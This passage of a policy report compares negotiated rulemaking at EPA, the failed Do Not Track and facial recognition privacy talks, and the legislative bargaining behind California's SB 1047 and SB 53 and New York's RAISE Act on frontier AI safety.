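|---|---|---|
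| All rules in Kerwin and Furlong's study | 1,108 | 872 |
| Their four negotiated rules | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| The 12, plus three unfinished ones treated as complete at the end of 1996 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The 12 rules took 2.8 years on average. Comparing them with Kerwin and Furlong's figures probably makes them look faster than they were, because Coglianese started counting when EPA publicly announced a negotiation, while Kerwin and Furlong used internal files that included months of earlier preparation. The median completed negotiation was about three months faster than the median rule, but a few very slow ones, including a pesticide rule for farmworkers that took almost seven years, raised the average. Either way, negotiation takes far more of people's time while it lasts.

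Supporters of negotiated rulemaking overestimated how often EPA's rules were challenged in court. Members of Congress and many scholars repeated a figure of 80%, but the rate from 1987 to 1991 was about 26%. Coglianese traced the 80% figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of EPA, and found that it rested on a rough staff estimate. The rate was 35% for significant rules under two major environmental laws, which are a fairer comparison for negotiated rules. Opponents went to court over six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50%.

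The agreement on a cleaner gasoline rule did not prevent lawsuits, though one report had called it nearly "litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part in the negotiations, sued over the publication of refiners' data. A trade group for tanker trucks, which had not been represented, sued because the rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried.

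Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules had the same 35% chance of being challenged in court as other significant rules, six or more of the 12 would still be challenged about one time in five. But the same data are strong evidence against a 1993 government review's claim that negotiation cut the rate to 20%, since at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time.

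Harter criticized both halves of the study. He said that counting from official notices made negotiations look longer than they were, and that outside events had delayed some of them. For example, Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act after negotiators had worked out a rule on leaks from chemical plants, and EPA made their agreement part of a much larger rule. Coglianese answered that he had counted only from the decision to negotiate, and that new laws delay ordinary rules too. He also recalculated as though EPA had finished the leaks rule in July 1990, when the committee's meetings were ending. The three major negotiated air rules still averaged 763 days, compared with 648 for major air rules in the Kerwin and Furlong study.

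Harter also thought it mattered who sued and why. He told Congress in 1996 that nobody had challenged a negotiated rule that the agency had issued intact. That was wrong, because chemical trade groups outside the talks had challenged part of an agreed furniture-coatings rule. But he had a point about participants, because if one of them sues after an agency departs from the agreed text, the agency broke the deal and the talks themselves may have worked. Some lawsuits also involve little conflict. A water-supply association sued over a drinking-water rule, kept talking to EPA and withdrew the suit within months. Judges decided only two of the six cases.

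Harter later put more weight on the quality of the rules, arguing that negotiated rules tended to be stricter and cheaper to carry out. Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this.

The studies are hard to interpret because agencies chose which rules to negotiate. Coglianese thought this choice should favour negotiation, because agencies are supposed to pick rules with few parties and good prospects of agreement. Four of EPA's 12 negotiated rules were major, a share close to that in the comparison group, so he saw no sign that the agency had picked unusually hard cases. But EPA negotiated over wood stoves partly because NRDC had already sued it. If agencies tend to negotiate where a lawsuit is likely, a 50% rate of legal challenges could be an improvement. Only random assignment of rules to the two procedures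 could settle this, and no agency has tried it.

### What the participants said

Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations, then about 50 participants in six ordinary rulemakings. In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2000) used the results to argue that cost, time and lawsuits are not enough to judge negotiated rulemaking by. They think legitimacy, meaning how acceptable a rule is to the people who helped develop it, should count at least as much.

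Negotiators reported more learning, better rules and greater satisfaction than people in ordinary rulemakings. They were more satisfied even after the researchers accounted for how much each person thought their organisation had gained. Two-thirds of negotiators believed they had substantially affected the outcome. Participants in both procedures gave similar answers about who had too much influence, most often naming EPA itself and big business. Negotiators named environmental groups slightly more often than participants in ordinary rulemakings did.

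Small organisations found it harder than larger ones to decide whether to join, and they felt short of resources by comparison, although the researchers found no sign that this had changed the results. A group with a few staff members may have to drop its other work to attend months of meetings.

These findings deserve some caution because seven of the eight negotiations had ended in agreement, and only six of the 101 interviewees came from the one that had failed. The researchers also left out the bitter farmworker case because they had trouble finding participants. Coglianese noted that the gap on one question was small enough to be due to chance, with 85% of negotiators and 76% of the others saying that their benefits at least equalled their costs. People who have spent months on an agreement may also want to believe that it was worth it. Freeman and Langbein answer that 95% of the negotiators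 named something they disliked, and that people in ordinary rulemakings had put in effort too.

Satisfaction also did not prevent lawsuits, as four of the rules in the sample drew court challenges. The interviews provide little evidence about whether the rules were good for anyone besides the people interviewed, because the researchers did not measure pollution or costs to the public.

### Does consensus favour the people at the table?

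When a committee needs unanimity, any member can block a proposal. Critics therefore expect a text no stronger than the most reluctant member will accept. They also fear capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Judge Richard Posner raised that fear in a 1996 case about student loans. A Department of Education official had promised companies that the department would follow the negotiators' consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. Posner wrote that this sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated", though he ruled that the promise was not enforceable.

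The law professor William Funk developed the argument from the wood stove case. Agencies are supposed to reason from evidence to a rule. In the stove talks, he wrote, negotiators used data as bargaining chips, and EPA then published an explanation that presented the compromises as its own analysis. Schuck and Kochevar think he idealises ordinary rulemaking, where interest groups also trade favours, but out of sight. They add that a negotiated rule still has to survive public comment and court review.

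That safeguard works better against unlawful rules than weak ones, because a judge can strike down a standard that breaks the law but will not normally replace a lawful one with something stricter. Outsiders also need the money and knowledge to object. The smallest stove makers, those selling fewer than 200 stoves a year, had no representative in the talks, and the negotiators never directly discussed how much looser the limit would have had to be to keep small firms in business. Larger manufacturers could accept a rule that removed some of their competitors, and startups fear the same outcome from AI rules.

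Giving each party a veto doesn't necessarily reduce a rule to the lowest common denominator, because a party that blocks an agreement may still be regulated. EPA faced a court deadline for its stove rule, so a manufacturer that blocked the agreement would have got whatever EPA wrote alone. Bargaining can also produce a stronger rule than the agency would have chosen. In 1991 EPA proposed that a power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks outside the formal procedure, the groups and the plant's owners settled on 90% averaged over a year, which gave the owners day-to-day flexibility and cut total emissions by more than EPA had proposed. Irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity had not taken part in the talks. They sued over the cost and lost.

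So a veto does less damage when the agency can and will act without an agreement. If the agency can't, or everyone expects it to do nothing, the party that most prefers the status quo loses little by refusing to agree.

### Why agencies rarely use it now

Agencies set up 63 negotiating committees between 1991 and 1999 but only 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar found 13 more announcements up to April 2013, and Congress had required the negotiation in 11 of those cases. The upfront cost put agencies off, and many found they could learn enough from workshops and informal meetings. Congress had also closed the Administrative Conference, the procedure's main supporter in government, in 1995, and it did not return until 2010.

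Schuck and Kochevar still recommend negotiated rulemaking for disputes among a moderate number of easily identified parties whose interests clearly conflict. They contrast these disputes with the 2002 talks on school standards under the No Child Left Behind Act. Congress wanted those talks to include civil rights groups, test publishers, private schools and representatives of several groups of disadvantaged children. Four non-profit groups and a parent sued over who had been left out.

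Frontier AI developers are easy to organise because there are only a handful of them. But the people at risk include almost everyone, and the advocates who might speak for them disagree about whether to seek audits or a halt. A committee of 25 would have to choose among these advocates. The European Union avoided that choice by involving about a thousand participants in its AI code, but this made direct bargaining much harder.

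## Do Not Track and facial recognition: two privacy negotiations that failed

EPA had to write a wood stove rule whether or not the negotiators agreed on one. In the 2010s, US officials encouraged companies and privacy advocates to negotiate over two technologies, but no agency had to write a rule if the talks failed. The talks on Do Not Track, a browser setting that sends websites a request not to track the user across the web, ran from 2011 to 2019 and ended with two documents that few companies adopted. Nine privacy groups walked out of the talks on facial recognition in June 2015.

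### What the signal did

When someone opens a news page, the browser usually also contacts advertising networks and measurement firms that the reader never chose to visit. These third parties can store a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, and use it to recognise the same browser on other sites. A browser with Do Not Track turned on sent an extra line, "DNT: 1", with each request. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines 1 to mean that the user prefers not to be tracked and 0 to mean that the user allows it, while no signal means no stated preference. The signal does not block tracking and protects users only if the companies receiving it comply, so someone had to define what counted as compliance.

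Ten consumer groups suggested a national Do Not Track list in 2007, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. The idea gained force in July 2010, when the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, called for an industry-led version. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014), a study based on interviews with participants, reports that advertisers were hostile at first. Browser makers began to take the proposal seriously after FTC staff endorsed it in December 2010.

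### The working group and its members

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, created a working group that first met in September 2011. The group planned two documents, one to define the Do Not Track signal and another to set out what a website must do when it receives the signal.

The group had strong political support. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which runs the advertising industry's self-regulation programme, promised to start work on honouring browser signals and expected to finish within nine months.

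By March 2014 the group listed 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts. A large company paid more than $68,000 to take part and a large non-profit $7,900, while the invited experts paid nothing. The DAA, its member associations and some of those associations' member companies all attended. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and privacy advocate, told Tene and Hughes that advertisers packed the group mainly so that it could not agree on anything they opposed. Some industry participants complained instead that only big multinationals could afford years of meetings.

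### What counts as tracking?

Advertisers mostly understood Do Not Track as a request to stop showing people ads based on their browsing. Privacy advocates and the FTC wanted companies to stop collecting browsing data. By June 2013 this disagreement had produced two rival texts, which W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) compares.

The June Draft, which co-chair Peter Swire had prepared with W3C staff, defined tracking as keeping or using data after a page had loaded, if that data could be tied to a particular user or device, and listed permitted uses. The DAA's text covered only browsing history, meaning the sites or addresses a user had visited.

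Suppose someone with Do Not Track turned on reads about off-road vehicles on several sites. Under the June Draft, an advertising network could not keep a record of these visits unless a permitted use applied. Under the DAA's text, the network could convert the visits into an interest score, delete the web addresses and keep showing the person ads for off-road vehicles. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234 with a score of 4 for such vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair, objected that this would restrict companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out did.

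One earlier proposal might have given each side what it needed most. In June 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and Stanford researchers in proposing that companies sort users into groups of at least 1,024 people. A company could target ads at a group without being able to single out a member. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but refused to give up cookies with unique numbers. They also wanted to keep detailed browsing records for security, billing and audits, in some cases for up to seven years. Advocates saw little benefit in hiding those records from marketing departments if the companies still held them.

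### Browsers that switched the signal on

In June 2012 the group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. Microsoft had announced days earlier that its next version of Internet Explorer would send it by default, and it confirmed the plan in August. Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed, on both sides, called Microsoft's decision a disaster for the talks. Advertisers had been willing to negotiate over an opt-out because they expected most people not to change the setting.

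Their own programme had given them good reason to expect that. Fewer than 2 million people, under 1% of the US population, had adopted the DAA's opt-out by April 2013. That July, a lawyer for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, said that 20–25% of its members' users were sending Do Not Track signals and that he expected the figure to approach 50%. He told the group that treating the signal as an industry opt-out was therefore "no longer tenable". By these rough figures, the promise had become more than twenty times as expensive, assuming companies lose about the same revenue for each person who opts out.

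Privacy advocates could not have restored the original terms even if they had wanted to. Antivirus programs, browser add-ons and Wi-Fi routers could also insert the signal, and websites could not reliably tell whether a person had chosen it. Fielding and Singer defend the rule against defaults by arguing that companies will respect the signal only if they believe the user chose it deliberately.

### The departures of 2013 and the final documents

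On July 15, 2013, the co-chairs chose the June Draft as the basis for further work. W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* states that "Consensus does not mean unanimity". Roy Fielding of Adobe objected that the chairs had weighed complaints about the DAA's text but apparently not those about the June Draft.

Mayer resigned at the end of the month. In his letter, printed in AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group*, he counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails. The group was 18 months behind schedule, and at least 23 points in the June Draft were still in dispute. Swire left in August to join a presidential review of intelligence agencies.

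The DAA withdrew from the W3C group in September and quoted Mayer's criticisms in its letter. It complained that the group had not defined tracking or the harm it was trying to prevent, and said it would look into browser signals in its own forum. Several of the DAA's member associations stayed in the group, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group*.

The remaining members eventually defined tracking as the collection of data about a person's activity across different contexts, such as unrelated companies' websites, and the use or sharing of that data outside the context it came from. Under *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), a third party that received the signal would need consent to build a profile across sites, but it could keep data for security, billing, fixing faults and limiting how often someone saw the same ad.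 A company could also disregard the signal if it told the browser so and gave its reasons in its privacy policy.

Even with that exit, too few companies adopted the rules for W3C to make them a full standard. It published both documents as notes, without its endorsement, and closed the group on January 17, 2019. Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser the next month, according to the University of Oxford (2020). The setting could even reduce privacy, because trackers can combine it with other browser features to recognise a user.

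### The facial recognition talks

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, opened talks in February 2014 on a voluntary code for companies that use facial recognition, but it had no power to impose one.

The privacy groups eventually asked industry to accept, at a minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they have never heard of tracking their movements and identifying them by name, according to the joint statement quoted by The Intercept (2015). In practice, a company would need a stranger's consent first. The law firm Mintz (2015) reported that industry representatives could not agree on any concrete situation in which companies should need consent to use facial recognition. After 16 months, all the privacy advocates who had taken part from the start left the talks, including EFF,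 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Consumer Federation of America.

NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, answered that consensus was still possible on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing, according to *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015). That control would have let people limit the sharing of their facial data with others who would not otherwise have access to it, but not decide whether a company could scan their face.

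The trade associations defended a weaker position than many of their own members had adopted. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies left facial recognition off unless customers opted in, which he credited partly to state laws. The talks continued without the privacy groups and produced guidelines in June 2016. Consumer Watchdog's *Statement On NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* called them "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals".

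### Why the talks failed

Companies could keep tracking people and scanning faces during the talks, and even if the talks collapsed. Tene and Hughes conclude that the advertising industry lost nothing by stalling because no regulation backed the W3C group. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, made the same complaint about facial recognition on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America. The law professor Margot Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, analysed the NTIA talks in terms of a penalty default, a rule that applies when parties fail to agree and that they dislike enough to keep negotiating. The DAA made its 2012 promise under pressure from both the White House and the FTC, but Congress never backed that pressure with a general privacy law.

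But a threat need not come from the law. In February 2013 Mozilla announced that its Firefox browser would block third-party cookies automatically. Mayer thought moves like this drew hints of concessions from advertisers, and that advocates had also softened when Microsoft's default put the talks at risk, but Tene and Hughes count Mozilla's announcement as another blow to the negotiations. Browser makers also compete with advertising companies, so neither side could rely on them to make a threat and then withdraw it in return for a deal.

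A privacy law does not automatically help, either. The EU's general privacy law took effect in May 2018, and the W3C group spent its last months trying to show that its signal could be used to manage the consent the law required. But the law did not name Do Not Track, and companies could ask for consent in other ways. In *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, Baycloud, a company that took part in the group, blamed both browser makers and advertisers for the signal's lack of adoption.

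The lack of an agreed measure was also an obstacle. In the technical part of the dispute, Wiley argued that scrambling an identifying number was enough to separate data from a person, while Mayer and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten thought companies could still work out whose data it was. Outsiders can see a cookie arrive in a browser, but they cannot easily check what a company keeps in its database. The negotiators behind the appliance deal, by contrast, had a laboratory test that either side could repeat.

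Still, the W3C group ended up with a definition, but companies ignored it. The privacy groups' rule on facial recognition was easy to understand, but industry rejected it. Much of the argument over what "tracking" meant was about which profitable practices would have to stop, and a better definition would not have settled that.

The W3C group's procedures wasted time. At a workshop before the group formed, participants hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred. Later they sometimes voted online, although W3C's rules called for consensus, with majority votes as a last resort. The chairs had little formal authority, so members could reopen old arguments almost indefinitely.

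But when the chairs finally made a major decision, the DAA left. A clearer voting rule might have produced a standard sooner, but advertisers might still not have followed it. W3C had already had this problem with P3P, a 2002 standard that let browsers read websites' privacy policies automatically. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of sites posted bogus policies to get around its cookie blocking. The lack of a credible threat therefore explains more than the group's size or rules do, because it accounts for both the slow talks and the lack of adoption afterwards.

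### Global Privacy Control: a similar signal with legal force

Global Privacy Control is a browser signal that lets users tell websites not to sell or share their data. Businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act must honour it. The law also defines selling and sharing, so companies and advocates do not have to agree on the terms first. The signal restricts companies less than privacy advocates wanted Do Not Track to, since a company may still collect data for its own use. The legal duty and the definition came together, so a comparison with Do Not Track cannot separate their effects.

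California has begun to punish companies whose opt-outs do not work. In September 2025 its privacy agency, CalPrivacy, joined the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut in a sweep of businesses that ignored the Global Privacy Control signal. That month CalPrivacy also fined a national retailer $1.35 million, partly for failing to recognise the signal, according to LexBlog (2025).

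In February 2026, Disney and ABC agreed to pay $2.75 million, the largest settlement under the law at that point (Koley Jessen's *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions* (2026)). Disney had accepted the signal, but the state alleged that its opt-outs only partly worked. For example, according to Mondaq, its web form stopped Disney's own advertising platform from using people's data but didn't stop Disney from sharing it with outside advertising companies.

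Later that month CalPrivacy fined PlayOn Sports, a media company that serves high school sports, $1.1 million. The agency said in its order that sending people to the DAA's opt-out tool, among others, did not satisfy the law (JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations* (2026)). The industry programme that the DAA had promoted when it left W3C was no longer enough to comply with the law.

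These cases don't show what share of websites comply, because regulators look for violators. The legal duty has not produced full compliance. *California Privacy Enforcement*, by the law firm InfoLawGroup, describes companies whose sites received opt-out requests but did not change how they handled data. A few million dollars is also a small sum for a company of Disney's size. But the duty has spread beyond California, and an earlier count by the Future of Privacy Forum found seven state laws requiring businesses to honour automatic opt-out requests.

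In August 2026, CalPrivacy's board voted unanimously to begin formal rulemaking on opt-out signals, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The rules would name Global Privacy Control as a valid example. Companies can try to influence the text, but they can no longer prevent a rule by walking out of negotiations.

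## California and New York: how two frontier AI safety laws were negotiated

Companies lost little when the privacy talks collapsed, because no agency would write a rule instead. They could not count on such inaction in California or New York, whose legislatures passed bills on catastrophic AI risk in 2024 and 2025. But each state's governor could veto a bill, so much of the bargaining was over what the governor would sign. By March 2026, both states had laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit or bans the release of dangerous models, although earlier bills in both states would have done both.

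### SB 1047 and its amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first of these bills, SB 1047. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to:

- secure the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (an early name for a safety framework) before training began;
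- test before release whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and take reasonable steps to prevent it;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor to check compliance.

Critical harm included mass casualties and damage of more than $500 million. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

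The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios's *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken American leadership in AI.

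In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written but promised to support it if the legislature made a long list of changes. It mainly objected that the state could penalise a company before any harm had occurred, for missing standards that nobody yet knew how to write. Anthropic had spent months on its own safety framework, and when it first tried to apply the framework to a product, it "uncovered many ambiguities".

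It proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Companies would write their own safety plans, and before any disaster the state would mostly limit penalties to companies that failed to publish or carry out a plan, or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company was liable. This would leave technical choices to the people who know the models best. But deterrence works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

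Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. It wanted whistleblower protection to cover direct employees but not contractors. The reporting and whistleblower requests failed in 2024 and came up again in later negotiations.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the groups sponsoring it, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The quality of a company's safety plan would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care, much as Anthropic had proposed.

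The sponsors gave up little in some of their concessions. For example, they removed a perjury clause that opponents had campaigned against. The startup investor Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but as Brookings pointed out, perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false.

The Frontier Model Division was also cut, but its main powers moved to an existing state agency. An opponent writing in From the New World complained that Wiener had eliminated it "in name only". The complaint had some merit, because the agency would write binding rules for auditors, whereas the division could only have issued guidance.

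Wiener said the amendments addressed the "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. However, the company still disliked the audit rules, the 72-hour deadline and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

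The amendments did not win over the other large developers. A letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Opponents had little reason to settle for half of what they wanted while a veto was possible, and 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition to the bill.

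### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting.

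Most of the August concessions concerned penalties and regulators, so they did little to answer this objection. But the objection probably does not fully explain the veto. The law Newsom signed a year later also relies on computing power, and it adds a revenue threshold that ties it even more closely to size. The two bills differed more in how much they required of developers. Newsom also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had economic reasons to listen to their complaints.

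### The expert group and "trust but verify"

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to help lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which would propose a different approach. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her AI startup had raised $230 million. The group's other leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

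The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes the group's approach as "trust, but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the group wanted them to disclose how they assess and reduce risks. The group compared developers with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and hid it.

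But the group did not think disclosure was enough, because developers alone cannot fully understand a technology that is changing so quickly. It called assessment by outsiders "essential", according to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Outsiders are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers, and they have less commercial stake in the results. The group also recommended that developers report incidents to the government and that whistleblowers be protected even when the conduct they expose is dangerous but legal.

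It partly agreed with Newsom about what the law should cover. It advised lawmakers to use computing power, if at all, as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve closer scrutiny. It cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown.

The report did not endorse any bill, which made it useful to both sides. Wiener presented his next bill as a way to carry out the report's recommendations, while trade groups cited the report to ask for changes to the bill. The report had at least narrowed the dispute, which was now mainly about how to write a transparency law.

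### SB 53: from the July text to the final law

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, required much less than SB 1047. The July 8, 2025 text required a large developer to publish a safety plan, publish a report when it released a model, and notify the attorney general of critical safety incidents. The developer did not need the ability to shut a model down, and the state could not forbid a release.

On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill. Its amendments required yearly independent audits, starting only in 2030 because people commenting on a draft of the expert report had doubted that enough qualified auditors existed. The amendments also required developers to report the first time a model crossed a danger threshold the developers had set.

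The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number."

Most of the later changes went the other way. The bill came out of another committee on August 29 with a weakening amendment, and dozens more edits followed by September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then listed what had changed since July "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, legislators had:

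- removed the audits;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited the duty to report theft of a model to cases that cause death or injury;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- replaced public disclosure of the risks from models used inside the company with confidential summaries for the state.

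It is hard to find out who asked for each change. Mebust said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had proposed particular edits, Wiener's office replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

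Several changes to the bill match objections in the trade groups' letters. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. The definition in the final law covers only a single incident. The groups also opposed letting the attorney general redefine which companies the law covers, and the final law instead has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature. They also warned that publishing safety plans "in specific detail" could help attackers. Under the final law, developers describe how they "approach" each subject, and in September the groups thanked Wiener for that change.

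Two other parts of SB 53 match what Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 in 2024. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, and the whistleblower rules leave out contractors. The trade groups had opposed any special whistleblower rules for AI companies. The final law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so it does not protect outside testers, who may be the first to see a dangerous model.

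The July revenue threshold of $100 million came from a proposal Anthropic had published that month, but nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for raising it to $500 million. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies did not ask for the increase in their September letter, where they opposed any threshold based on a developer's size. They still considered a $1 million fine excessive for paperwork errors and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation. Nobody has taken credit for removing the audits or for adding the injury requirement in cases of theft, either.

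The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29. The committee listed nine registered opponents, compared with 165 for SB 1047, though several of the nine were trade associations that speak for many companies. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. The law allows a limited version of this, letting the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule.

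### Was it a good trade?

Supporters think the law will produce the evidence lawmakers need to write better rules later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "evidence-generating policy" because nobody yet knows what all the harms will be. This approach addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. It also gives sceptics of catastrophic risk a reason to accept the law, since the reports might show the danger is smaller than advocates fear.

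The law also improves on voluntary commitments, which a company could quietly drop. A developer that publishes a framework must now follow it, and must publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8 partly because developers in a close race might otherwise cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up.

Critics reply that legislators gave up most of the provisions that would have made models safer. Each developer writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum standard for what the framework must achieve, so a company can make violations less likely by promising little. Anthropic itself warned in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone could let companies declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It considered stronger incentives essential, such as liability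 for catastrophes. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own rules but creates no new liability for harm.

Anthropic's endorsement also shows that the final bill was weaker in some respects than at least one developer would have accepted. The company said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and that regulators should be able to update the rules, though legislators had just cut back the provisions for both.

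The fines are for breaking the reporting rules or a company's own framework, and victims can still sue under ordinary law. This weakens the criticism from the San Francisco Public Press, which calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills 50 people amounts to $20,000 a life. The fine is still a small incentive to comply, since it comes to at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

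The narrower definition of an incident weakens the supporters' case more, because the law will collect less of the evidence that was supposed to justify it. The expert group had recommended incident reports partly because other industries learn from near misses. Woodside explained that someone who steals a model can train away its safety features. Any resulting injury may come months later or somewhere the developer cannot see. California would learn of the theft only after the harm, when a warning would be least useful.

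### New York: the governor offers California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept several provisions that California gave up, including a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They then had to negotiate with Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill.

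MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a New York governor, besides signing or vetoing a bill, can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she signs the bill and legislative leaders agree to pass her changes the following year. Her bargaining position is very strong because sponsors who refuse her changes risk a veto.

In December 2025 Hochul crossed out the entire text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. AI companies had been asking her to bring the bill closer to California's law. That same week, the political group Leading the Future began running ads against Bores, a candidate for Congress, claiming that the bill would "crush jobs".

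Frontier developers would have to comply with California's SB 53 from January 2026 anyway, so a copy of it in New York would require little more of them. It would also add little safety, so the sponsors needed provisions that went beyond it. Hochul at first treated her text as a final offer, and the talks stalled, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). But a veto would have left her without a frontier AI law of her own, which was probably one reason she compromised.

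She signed the bill on December 19 after agreeing to several additions. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Their safety plans must describe in "detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California requires them to describe only how they "approach" risks. New York will also set up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services.

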